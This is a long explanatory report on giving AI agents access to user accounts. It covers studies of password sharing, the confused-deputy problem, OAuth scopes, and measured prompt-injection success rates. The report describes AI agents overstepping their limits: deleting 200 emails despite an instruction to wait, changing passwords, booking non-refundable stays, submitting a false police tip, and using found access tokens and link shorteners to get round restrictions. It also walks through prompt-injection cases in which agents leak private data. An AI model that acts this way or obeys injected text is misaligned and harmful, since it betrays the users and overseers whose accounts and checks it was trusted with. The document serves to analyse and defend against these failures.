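Many people skip the formal arrangements and hand over the password. *Normal and Easy* (Song, Faklaris and colleagues, 2019) reports two surveys of American workers conducted in 2018. The first asked 98 people open questions about how and why they shared accounts with colleagues, and the second asked 288 people how common each practice was. The second group shared an average of 11.4 accounts each, including company email, Facebook and parcel-delivery accounts. This average doesn't apply to all workers, because the researchers recruited only people who shared at least one account.

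The second survey collected details of 814 accounts. For 34% of them, people passed on a new password by word of mouth, and for 19% they wrote it on paper or a board. They used a password manager for only 6%. A worker at a small manufacturer said the staff limited access by taking the passwords off the board when a stranger joined and putting them back after the probation period.

Taking access away was less reliable. When somebody left, colleagues changed the password in 42% of responses and did nothing in 19%. One employee leaving on bad terms changed several passwords and a recovery email address. Shared logins also made the records less useful. A retail worker recalled wrong entries in a financial account and no way to confirm who had made them.

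Participants shared whole Google Drive and Microsoft Office 365 accounts even though both services let users share a single file, so lack of choice doesn't fully explain account sharing. Several said that sharing the account saved them from forwarding links and changing permissions. Song and colleagues call account sharing an "all-or-nothing approach to delegation" and propose logins that expire and access restricted to the data a task needs. Their results suggest that such features would have to be nearly as easy to use as telling a colleague the password.

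In banking, alternatives to sharing a login are often missing. Latulipe, Dsouza and Cumbers (2022), in *Unofficial Proxies*, surveyed 42 people in Canada who help older adults with their banking and found that the helpers often knew the login. Foong (2025), in *The Prevalence and Predictors of Digital Proxy Behavior in the United States*, reports that 59% of the helpers in that survey knew the login and 28% had formal access.

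Forty-two people are too few to establish a national rate, but when Barber, Soubutts and colleagues repeated the study in the UK for *Beyond the 'Unofficial Proxy'* (2025), they also found helpers banking through unofficial means. In Devon Fields Consulting's *Hidden Heroes* (2026), 54% of 849 British people who help others with money had no formal authority to do so, though that sample wasn't nationally representative either.

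Foong's own survey gives a better idea of scale, because its 657 respondents resembled the US adult population. About 49% had helped another adult with online financial or medical accounts. Roughly a third of these helpers had used informal access, which Foong estimates at 18 million people nationally. Informal access includes fairly harmless cases, such as sitting beside a parent who types the password. About 10% of all respondents had logged in with the owner's credentials, and about 7% had used an account when the owner wasn't there.

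The other two-thirds did not necessarily have limited access. Foong counts a joint bank account as formal access, and a joint owner can usually spend the whole balance. A joint account gives the helper permission to act, but also as much power as a shared password would.

Havens notes that Canadian banks forbid password sharing in their terms, so an older person who does it has no legal protection. A dishonest helper may also be able to guess the owner's other passwords from the shared one. *Understanding How People Share Passwords* surveyed 300 US users and found that almost a third reused a personal password, or a variant of one, on a shared account.

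Latulipe and Havens (2024), in *Password sharing is common for older adults*, blame the banks for not giving caregivers a better way to help. They prefer a proxy account, which gives the helper a separate login whose permissions the owner or the bank can limit. Havens built a working mock-up and tried it with 21 older adults and helpers. Both groups strongly approved, mainly because it made the helper's actions visible and legitimate. The study measured opinions, so it couldn't show whether proxy accounts reduce theft. Of 55 finance apps that Havens examined, 23 supported joint accounts and only one, a government-funded service in India, supported proxy accounts. Proxy logins are much more common in American health portals, so they are workable where institutions choose to build them.

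### Which of these supports an AI agent keeps

Askell's remark that intermediate permissions are scarce is therefore about right for Canadian online banking but too strong for office work. An assistant with Send on Behalf permission and Author access to a calendar can do a lot of useful work without being able to read the boss's mail. But existing permissions tend to limit the type of action more than the particular task. A card can enforce a spending limit, but no setting in Exchange's list would let an assistant send only one message to one colleague.

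An employer can accept giving such broad access because an assistant who abuses it may lose their job, reputation or freedom. An AI agent has no wages or career to lose and cannot go to prison. The company that makes the agent can lose customers or face a lawsuit, so it has a reason to prevent common failures but much less reason to care about one user's $900 ticket.

An AI agent also has no separate legal identity. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so the agent can't owe the user a duty of loyalty or compensate the user for breaking it. Any claim has to be against a person or a company. A standard fidelity bond covers losses from dishonest employees, not from faulty software.

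Limits that a service enforces do carry over to AI agents. A mailbox permission that excludes sending stops a program as well as a person, and a card with a $400 limit will decline a $900 ticket whoever enters the number. The agent would need its own account to use such a mailbox permission, because Exchange grants these rights to other account holders. If the agent used the user's login instead, the records would not show which of them had acted, the same problem as with a shared office account.

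Account statements and alerts work less well for AI agents than for human assistants because agents act faster. A dishonest assistant might need an afternoon to send a hundred emails, whereas an agent could send them before the user looked at the first alert. Because an agent isn't limited by human speed, a service would have to set an explicit limit, such as a maximum number of messages per hour. Two-person approval still works if the user is the second person. A second AI model is a weaker substitute when the same misleading web page could fool both models.

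An agent is easier to restrict than a person in one respect, because a user can give it the narrowest possible permission, read its every action and cut off its access the same day without offending anyone. Limits on a person can seem like distrust. In Song and colleagues' second survey, people gave trust and connection as a reason for sharing 8% of the accounts, and Havens left some warnings out of the banking prototype to avoid making honest helpers feel accused.

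## How can an attacker use the access an agent holds?

An AI agent that reads an email from a stranger asking for its user's bank statements may send them, whereas a human assistant would normally delete the email. The agent uses the access its user gave it to follow the attacker's instructions, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password or break into the bank.

### A program with two sources of authority

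Programs made this kind of mistake long before language models existed. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone gets it to use its rights for the wrong party. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. They could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. That directory also contained the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the file for debugging output. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

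According to Hardy, the compiler held authority from both the customer and Tymshare, and could not specify which it was using for a particular write. Checking for the billing file's name would have protected only that file, and banning writes to the whole directory would have blocked people with good reason to write there. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

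Hardy preferred capabilities, which both identify a file and carry the right to use it. Under that system, a customer who wanted debugging output would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file. Customers would have had no capability for the billing records, so they could not have passed one to the compiler.

An agent in a user's account is in a worse position than Tymshare's compiler because it can receive instructions from people who aren't entitled to give it any, such as someone who writes a malicious web page. Tymshare's customers were entitled to instruct the compiler, and the attack abused only their ability to choose a file. Capabilities would restrict what the agent can affect, but they wouldn't help it identify whose instructions it is following.

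### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is text in a page, email or file that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) traces the problem to how a language model receives its input. The user's request, the agent maker's rules and the web page the agent is reading all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the small units of text it processes. So the model can't reliably use an instruction's source to decide how much weight to give it.

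Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the website runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Language models have no equally dependable way to keep commands separate from other text. Their makers also cannot simply train them to ignore instructions in documents, because users often want an agent to follow some of those instructions, such as the check-in steps in an airline's email.

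In prompt injection, the user is the victim and may see nothing unusual. People often confuse it with jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its maker's rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email containing a hidden request for the last month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent also forwards those messages. The attacker doesn't have to pick a victim, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

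The service will struggle to detect the attack because the request arrives in the user's own session, perhaps from the user's own computer. Defences against stolen passwords look for signs such as an unfamiliar device, which may be absent here. A cryptographic signature that identifies ChatGPT as the sender doesn't help either, because the signature is valid even when an attacker has misled ChatGPT. A service that has issued an access token can at least refuse any request outside the token's scope.

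### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads content the attacker could have written, and can send information out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft. An agent without access to private data has nothing worth stealing. If it reads only trusted content, the attacker can't get instructions to it. If it can't send anything out, it may still follow the malicious instruction, but the data won't reach the attacker.

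The last of these, the ability to send data out, is harder to remove than it looks, because an agent can leak data without sending an email. It can load an image from a web address that contains the data, or show the user a link that contains it. Full access to a mailbox is enough to supply all three ingredients, because the mailbox holds private messages, strangers can write to it, and the agent can send from it.

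Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely. That is sound advice for someone connecting tools for convenience, but it would rule out many ordinary errands. Even the flight booking needs the traveller's details, the airline's pages and an outgoing email. A user who wants an agent to book the flight can only limit each of the three, for instance by letting the agent email just one colleague.

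The rule is also limited to data theft. An agent that can't send anything out can still delete a folder of mail if it follows an instruction in a message, and an agent without access to private data can still buy the wrong thing with a stored card.

### Three disclosed cases

Researchers have found the combination in many products. Willison lists 14 demonstrations from April 2023 to February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. The makers promptly fixed almost all of the flaws, usually by closing the route through which the data left. Such a fix could leave the model as easy to fool as before.

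One case from 2025 involved a connector for GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. The connector let an agent read public bug reports, open the user's private projects and propose public changes to code. An attacker could therefore write a bug report that led the agent to copy private material into a public proposal. This was possible because a single grant covered both public and private projects. If the agent's token had covered only the public project, the agent would have had no private material to copy.

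In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a company's mail and files. An incoming email could cause Copilot to leak internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers.

In August 2025, Brave, which makes a competing browser, disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser that let an attacker use the accounts the user was signed in to. Hidden text in a Reddit comment could make Comet fetch a one-time login code from the user's Gmail and post it on Reddit. Perplexity changed Comet before Brave published, but Brave found in further tests that the fix was incomplete. Gmail and Reddit were working normally, since each received ordinary requests from a browser in which the user was signed in.

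### How an agent carries data between websites

An ordinary browser enforces the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one page from reading data that belongs to a page with a different origin. The origin is the combination of the scheme (such as https), host name and port number in a page's address. A script on a shopping site therefore can't read the mailbox open in the next tab. The policy doesn't stop a person from copying a line from an email and pasting it into a shop's form, because the person has chosen to do so.

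An agent can carry information from one site to another, as a person does by copying and pasting, but it does so automatically. It keeps a history of what it has seen, so details from a bank's page may still be in the model's input when the agent reaches a public forum. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a malicious page could exploit this in agentic browsers, which are browsers or browser extensions that let an agent read pages and click.

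They built imitations of ten kinds of website that hold private information, including banks, airlines and mailboxes, and of five kinds where a leak would do harm, such as Reddit, GitHub and Google Forms. In each run, the agent first did a harmless task on a private page and then another on a page that contained an injected instruction. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker had asked for.

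All five browsers leaked. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, leaked in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, leaked in 92 of 150. The researchers had to run these two products by hand, so they tried each pair of sites only three times, too few to say which pairs are the most dangerous. They ran the open-source browsers 100 times per pair. One of these, BrowserOS with GPT-5.4, leaked from a staff-records page to Reddit in 3% of runs, but leaked to Google Forms in every run for nine of the ten kinds of private page. One likely reason is that a form's owner controls everything on it and can ask for personal details without seeming odd, while a Reddit commenter controls only the comment.

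Those attacks were handwritten, and the leak rate usually rose when a second AI model refined the text over repeated tries. For SeeAct, an older agent running on OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of leaks from airline pages to Reddit rose from 42% to 84%.

Some leaks happened without an attacker. Web pages can embed other pages in a frame, and the same-origin policy normally stops the two from reading each other's content. Wang, Chen and colleagues put a private page in a frame on a public one, then asked BrowserOS to summarise the public page and write the summary into a text box on it. The summary included the private data every time. The researchers saw no leaks when the agent visited the two pages one after the other with no injected text.

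They propose restoring the policy for agents by asking the user before data crosses from one origin to another. *SPIDES* (2026), a paper on controlling the flow of information in browser agents, argues that origins are the wrong boundary. Some crossings are harmless, and the flight errand needs them to get the itinerary from the airline to the calendar and the mail service. Some leaks also happen within a single site. In one of the paper's examples, a direct message on a social network leads the agent to copy the user's private recovery address into their public profile. The address and the profile are on the same origin, so a rule based on origins would allow the copy.

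### How often do attacks succeed?

An attack's measured success rate depends on the model, its safeguards, the attacker's skill and the number of attempts. Anthropic published unusually detailed figures for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The model's safeguards include probes, which inspect incoming content for injected instructions. In the browser test, it also used auto mode, which checks the agent's outgoing actions and can block them.

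| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser use | 10 | 2.64% of attempts; 10 of 110 scenarios | No successes |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Coding, with a newly strengthened attacker | 200 | 56.87% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts; 36 of 40 scenarios |

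The zero for browser use is encouraging, but attackers may still be able to fool the agent. With no successes in 1,100 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.27% at 95% confidence, even if every attempt were independent. Anthropic's testers also reused attacks they had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

In coding tests, an earlier automated attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan, the security company that built it, trained a stronger version for longer, which succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model in the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test far easier for the attacker than a real attack, because the attacker practises on the same scenarios used in the test. A real attacker usually can't see the target's set-up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

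Other safety measures can also weaken an agent's defenses against attack. When a request to Fable 5.1 looks like a hacking or biology question, a filter may pass it to an older Claude model, which can be easier to fool. These older models accounted for every successful attack in the strengthened coding test and 21 of the 29 in the browser test. None of the 2,826 coding requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

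Gray Swan runs a benchmark for comparing different companies' models, which it created with model developers and the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes. The benchmark draws on attacks from public competitions. In September, attackers had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and a 1.0% chance within 15. Within 15 attempts, they had a 9.2% chance against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and a 24% to 53% chance against most others.

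These figures go out of date quickly. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that in July, Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate on the benchmark, 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, the same model's rate was 4.8%. In between, Anthropic's reported results had expanded to cover 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios, and the tests had begun to include the substitute models.

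UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, citing TechCrunch, reports that two Google models had the best results on Gray Swan's public tracker around the start of December. Gemini 4 Argon had a 2.3% chance of being compromised across 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, with Claude models close behind. The worst result was 94.3%, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download. The risk therefore depends heavily on the model, and a user of a consumer agent may not know which model it runs on.

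AI makers haven't always published enough to allow their models to be compared. A mid-2026 VentureBeat survey found that OpenAI had published one score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks, and that Google had published no injection tests for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has since developed an automated attacker of its own. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company's latest models had already done too well on the usual tests for those tests to show further progress.

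Attack success rates still fell clearly on most tests over 2026. In February, VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen, and that the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in only two of 14 scenarios over the same number of attempts. But according to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Even a very low success rate is useful to an attacker who can send the same message widely. At 0.1% per attempt, an email read by a million agents would succeed about 1,000 times.

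For the single user in the flight example, the limited grant became better than full logins once the chance of misuse passed one task in 4,900. If attacks succeed 2.64% of the time, as in the browser test without safeguards, the agent would have to meet an attack in about one of every 130 tasks to reach that point, leaving aside its own mistakes. If a better attacker succeeded 57% of the time, as in the coding test, an attack in one of every 2,800 tasks would be enough. An agent that reads a mailbox is likely to meet more attacks than one that visits only a bank's own pages, because anyone can send email to the mailbox.

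### What a limited grant changes

Limited permissions restrict what an agent can do after an attacker fools the model, but they don't make the model harder to fool. They work only if something outside the model enforces them. A $400 cap that exists only in the prompt doesn't provide this protection, because the model reads it in the same stream of text as the attacker's instructions.

Suppose the agent booking the flight reads a malicious instruction, perhaps in a hotel advertisement on the airline's site, and follows it. The limited grant allows one payment to the airline under $400, one new calendar event and one message to the colleague.

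| What the attacker wants | With full logins | With the limited grant |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to other accounts | The agent can request password resets and read the messages | The agent can't read the mailbox |
| Money | Repeated purchases, up to the card's limit | One payment to the airline, under $400 |
| Private information | Mail, calendar and past trips, sent to anyone | Details the agent sees while booking, sent to the colleague |
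| Disruption | Deleted mail, cancelled trips | One wrong ticket, one wrong event, one misleading message |

The limited grant leaves an attacker with unattractive options, but they can still do harm. Buying the wrong ticket costs the user money but earns the attacker nothing, unless the attacker has a stake in the sale. The message to the colleague is more useful to the attacker because it comes from a trusted address and could contain a link to a fake login page. Using a fixed template for the itinerary would remove most of that opportunity.

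The permissions granted may also leave ways to send private data out. If the agent can add guests to a calendar event, it can email private details to a stranger in the invitation. Permission to create "one new event" must therefore exclude adding guests. A browser that can open any address is another way to send data out, so the agent should be able to reach only the sites the errand needs.

Separate grants can also combine. If the same agent read the user's medical letters that morning and still has them in its history, the narrow flight grant is enough to send them to the colleague. If the agent loses one errand's access before starting the next, and starts each errand with an empty history, an attack on the flight booking can reach only the flight booking.

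## What do agents do wrong with legitimate access when nobody attacks?

In the flight example, q covered the agent's own mistakes as well as attacks. An agent can delete the wrong emails or buy the wrong ticket without reading any malicious text, using access the user deliberately gave it.

Such mistakes have at least four causes, which the flight errand can illustrate. The agent may misread the request or the page it is working on, and book the wrong Friday. It may lose an earlier instruction, for example by comparing so many fares that the $400 limit drops out of the text the model receives. It may treat an action as allowed because the account makes it available, such as spending the user's air miles when the payment page offers them. And when a website or tool refuses something, the agent may find another way to finish the task, such as paying with another card saved in the browser after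 the airline declines the first.

In all these cases, the agent is still working on the user's task. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for a different problem, in which a model acts on its own motivation against the user's instructions, for example by protecting another model.

### Misread requests and pages

Before Meta launched its consumer agent Muse in September 2026, employees tried it on real accounts under its internal name, Hatch. The Information's *Inside Meta’s Efforts to Ensure Its Upcoming ‘Hatch’ AI Agent Won’t Go Rogue* reported some bad results. In one case, according to Kumari's *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers*, Hatch moved Chase Travel points into a hospitality account instead of carrying out the expected task. Without the wording of the request, it is hard to tell whether the agent misread it or made the transfer as a step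 towards the right goal.

An agent can also misread a page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an evaluation in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. The instruction was clear, but the agent had to work out which button would submit the form, and a button labeled "Continue" can open a review page on one shop's site and charge the card on another.

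Limited permissions do little to prevent mistakes caused by misreading, because the wrong action is often the same type as the right one. An agent allowed to buy one ticket under $400 can still buy it for the wrong Friday.

### Lost instructions

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw to her main inbox. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer where it was working.

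Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, attributes the failure to context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a long task fills the window, as a large inbox quickly does, the software around the model replaces the older part of the history with a summary. If the summary leaves out the user's instruction to wait, the model continues with the request to tidy the inbox but no record of that instruction.

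Yue had tested the agent for weeks on a small inbox, where it worked well. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she calls the incident a "rookie mistake" and says those weeks made her overconfident. If the small inbox never triggered compaction, no number of successful runs there would have revealed this failure. Starting small can miss failures that appear only when an agent has a lot to read, even though it is a sensible way to get to know a human assistant.

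OpenClaw runs commands without approval by default, so Yue's instruction was probably the only check. An approval step built into the software would have survived the compaction.

### Available actions and allowed ones

In August 2026, a Meta employee reported that Hatch had gone into Gmail and then changed the password of an account on a health-tracking website without consent. Kumari also reports that Hatch sent an email without permission and revealed a password from a dedicated Gmail account. Nobody appears to have told Hatch it could change passwords, but access to the mailbox may have been enough to do so. Meta reportedly responded by requiring approval for sensitive actions and keeping reset links in a separate vault.

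Similar reports continued after the launch. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!*, which carries a Reuters investigation from November, says an employee's Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Muse reminded another employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, though she didn't recall giving Muse access to other apps.

Reuters worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit, to find out how this could happen. When testers asked Muse to read Signal messages, it bypassed the connector tool through which users link their apps. On an Android phone, it took the text from notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and Apple's accessibility tools for people with disabilities. An iPhone blocked the same requests.

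Meta replied that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant, although one employee had found notification access switched on by default. Even with explicit consent, a person who lets an app see notifications so that it can follow a parcel hasn't obviously agreed to let it read private chats, which the same permission allows. Apple has since restricted the accessibility tools on Macs and introduced a separate set of permissions for agents.

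Agents inside companies can make the same mistake. Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for businesses, describes a test in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. The agent's job was to file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request and tried to change the permissions itself, although the tester had given it no authority to grant access.

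Vuppala doesn't name the company or say whether the attempt succeeded, so the story is weak evidence of how often agents do this. The proposed remedy is more useful. It gives the agent a connection that can only check who has access. A separate service can change access, but it acts only on an approver's recorded decision. The application then refuses the agent's attempt to change access, whether the cause is a deadline, a malicious document or the model's own reasoning.

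A false police tip shows the weakness of listing only what an agent must not do. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. It filled in the tip form, writing that the sender recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page described no suspect. According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, the agent's instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting destructive content but did not mention forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of starting from no access and listing what is permitted would have helped.

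### Working around a refusal

The police tip is one of the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026). The report sorts the cases into four categories: Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

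Search Engine Journal notes that Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish the task as given. Many of the cases began with an unclear or impossible task. In one, Claude Mythos 5 had to identify where a photograph was taken and tried a local government's property map, but its ability to click through web pages was limited. It found access tokens in the site's settings file and used them to query the map's server directly. The site sends that file to every visitor's browser, so Claude didn't have to break in to get the tokens, but it used them to reach data otherwise available only for a fee.

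Sometimes the obstacle was only a malfunction or a mistake. In one evaluation, an unreleased model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Mint reports that several times, when the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real website and submitted the real form. A human assistant would probably have asked what to do.

The link shorteners are minor in themselves, but Anthropic set the fetch tool's length limits partly to block prompt injection. An agent that is only trying to finish its task can therefore bypass a protection against attackers.

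Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the security incidents it reported in July and September. It found the tip on September 28, and the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". According to a White House statement reported in Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, the company discovered the incidents in late September, after the activity had stopped. Anthropic is still scanning transcripts, the saved records of what its models did, and plans to disclose any further cases.

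Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also dropped some public evaluations, restricted the fetch tool and began fixing or removing training environments that encourage Claude to get around restrictions. New blocking measures stopped every reported case in Anthropic's tests, though the company already knew what those cases looked like. Search Engine Journal notes that the report announces no change to web access in Claude's customer products.

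### How often does this happen?

Nobody has published the number of ordinary errands that agents complete without incident, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the known cases. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about Muse, an app with more than 10 million downloads. Dividing the posts by the downloads would be meaningless, because the posts came from employees, who use different versions from the public, according to *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026). Meta calls the examples "isolated incidents" and has an interest in saying so, while journalists have an interest in the most striking stories. Incident lists, such as the one that includes OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), record failures but not successful tasks.

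Even an AI company with full records can find it hard to decide which transcripts to count when calculating how often incidents occur. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four serious incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about. That is about one in 120 million transcripts, but Claude may have had no chance to reach the internet in many of them. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access. It found three of the four incidents, or about one in 47,000 transcripts.

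Tests designed to provoke misbehaviour produce much higher rates. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports a total failure rate of 0.8% for that model on a test of destructive actions, compared with 25.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. In a harder set of coding tests, where the testers wrote the beginning of the model's output and let it continue, the rate of destructive behaviour was 18–25% for Mythos Preview and 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did better than the older model in both cases, but its results differ so much between the two tests that neither can be used to estimate how it would behave in somebody's inbox.

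Anthropic's monitoring also found that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single output, and one errand can take dozens. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and each completion carried the same independent risk, about one in 200 errands of 50 completions would include a workaround. That is well above the flight example's threshold of one in 4,900, but most workarounds would do far less harm than the misuse assumed there.

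In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, agents took unsanctioned actions, including attempts to deceive real people, in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), according to Kumari. But the agents, which included Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were working on hacking challenges, where breaking rules is closer to the task than it is when booking a flight.

Surveys of companies have different weaknesses. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* cites a SailPoint survey in which 39% of respondents said agents had accessed unauthorised systems. SailPoint sells software for controlling such access, and its figure doesn't distinguish a company with one error in a million tasks from one with an error every day.

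### Would a limit have prevented the harm?

In a few cases, the harm came from what the agent told someone. Hatch directed an employee to place an order on a scam website. In March 2026, a Meta engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, and an employee acted on it. For almost two hours, engineers could see company and user data they weren't authorised to view, according to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent had only answered a question.

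Muse also sent an employee two bank balances during a chat about fishing. The employee had never discussed banking with it and feared that the figures belonged to someone else. A member of Meta's AI team said the model had hallucinated, or made things up, because of built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions. Reuters couldn't establish whether the balances were real.

The table considers limits that software enforces, since an instruction to the model had already failed in Yue's case.

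| Case | Access the agent held | Narrower grant | Approval before the action | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatch moved travel points | Travel account | Yes, if it excluded transfers | Yes, if the employee read the details | Only if the points scheme allows it |
| OpenClaw deleted 200 emails | Whole mailbox | Yes, without the right to delete | Yes | Yes, if the mail service kept the messages |
| Hatch changed a password | Gmail | Probably, if it hid reset messages | Yes | Mostly, since the owner can reset it again |
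| Hatch sent an email | Email account | Yes, if it allowed only drafts | Yes | Only with a delay before sending |
| Muse booked an Airbnb | A way to book and pay | Yes, without the right to pay | Yes | No, the stay was non-refundable |
| Company assistant tried to grant access | Connection to the permission system | Yes, if it could only check access | Yes | Partly, since people can't unsee data |
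| Claude sent a false police tip | Open web | Yes, if it barred sending forms | Yes | Only by sending a correction |
| Claude queried the map server | Open web | Only with a strict list of addresses | Only if it covered each request | No |
| Meta's agent gave a wrong answer | Internal forum | Perhaps, without the right to post | Only if the engineer spotted the error | Not for data already seen |
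| Hatch recommended a scam shop | Web browsing | No | No, the employee placed the order | Only through a refund |
| Muse sent bank balances | Disputed | No, if it invented them | No, unless someone checked every message | No |

Narrower permissions or an enforced approval step would have dealt with most of the cases in which an agent acted inside an account. Undoing the action is less reliable, because it mostly works only while the effect stays inside the account. These three measures do little about bad advice, which an agent can give without any special permission.

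The table probably makes limits look better than they are. Almost every case involved an agent with broad access, and a reader who already knows what went wrong can easily name the permission to remove, but a user has to choose permissions beforehand. Cases where an agent gives up on a useful task because its permissions are too narrow also rarely make the news.

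## How can a service grant an agent part of an account?

An agent can hold narrow access only if the service can issue it. Most large online services that let outside programs into an account use OAuth, a standard that gives the program its own token instead of the user's password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical use, in which a calendar service reads a user's itinerary from an airline. OAuth's designers wanted access to continue while the user was offline, which also suits an agent that watches fares overnight.

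### From request to revocation

Suppose the agent booking the flight needs to see when the user is free, and the user keeps a Google calendar. The agent's maker has already registered the agent with Google and received an identifier for it. Letting the agent see the calendar then takes six steps.

1. The agent opens a Google page in the user's browser. The link contains the agent's identifier, the scopes the agent wants and the address to which Google should return the user.
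2. The user signs in on Google's page, so the password doesn't pass through the agent. Google shows the agent's name and a plain description of each scope, and the user agrees or refuses.
3. Google sends the browser back to the agent's address with a code that works only once and soon expires.
4. The agent's software exchanges the code for an access token, and usually for a longer-lived refresh token as well. It must also prove that it began the request, so somebody who intercepts the code can't use it.
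5. The agent sends the access token with each request to the calendar. Google checks that the token is genuine and current and that its scope covers the request. If the scope allows only reading, Google refuses to delete an event, whatever instructions the model has picked up along the way.
6. The access token expires after about an hour. The agent can use the refresh token to get another without involving the user.

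The user can cancel the grant in the Google account's settings, which disables the refresh token but doesn't affect the user's own login. Some services issue access tokens that their computers can check without consulting the system that issued them, so a token still works after the user cancels the grant, until it expires. On these services, tokens with riskier permissions therefore need shorter lifetimes.

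### Gmail's choice of scopes

On Google's consent page, a user can often untick one scope and allow another, but can't make a scope narrower. The user therefore depends on the list that Google has written. Gmail's list includes these scopes:

| Scope | What it allows | Problem for the flight errand |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.send | Sending messages, without reading any | No limit on recipients or on the number of messages |
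| gmail.metadata | Reading labels and headers, such as sender and subject | Covers the whole mailbox, yet leaves out the text of the itinerary |
| gmail.readonly | Reading all messages and settings | Includes private mail and password-reset messages |
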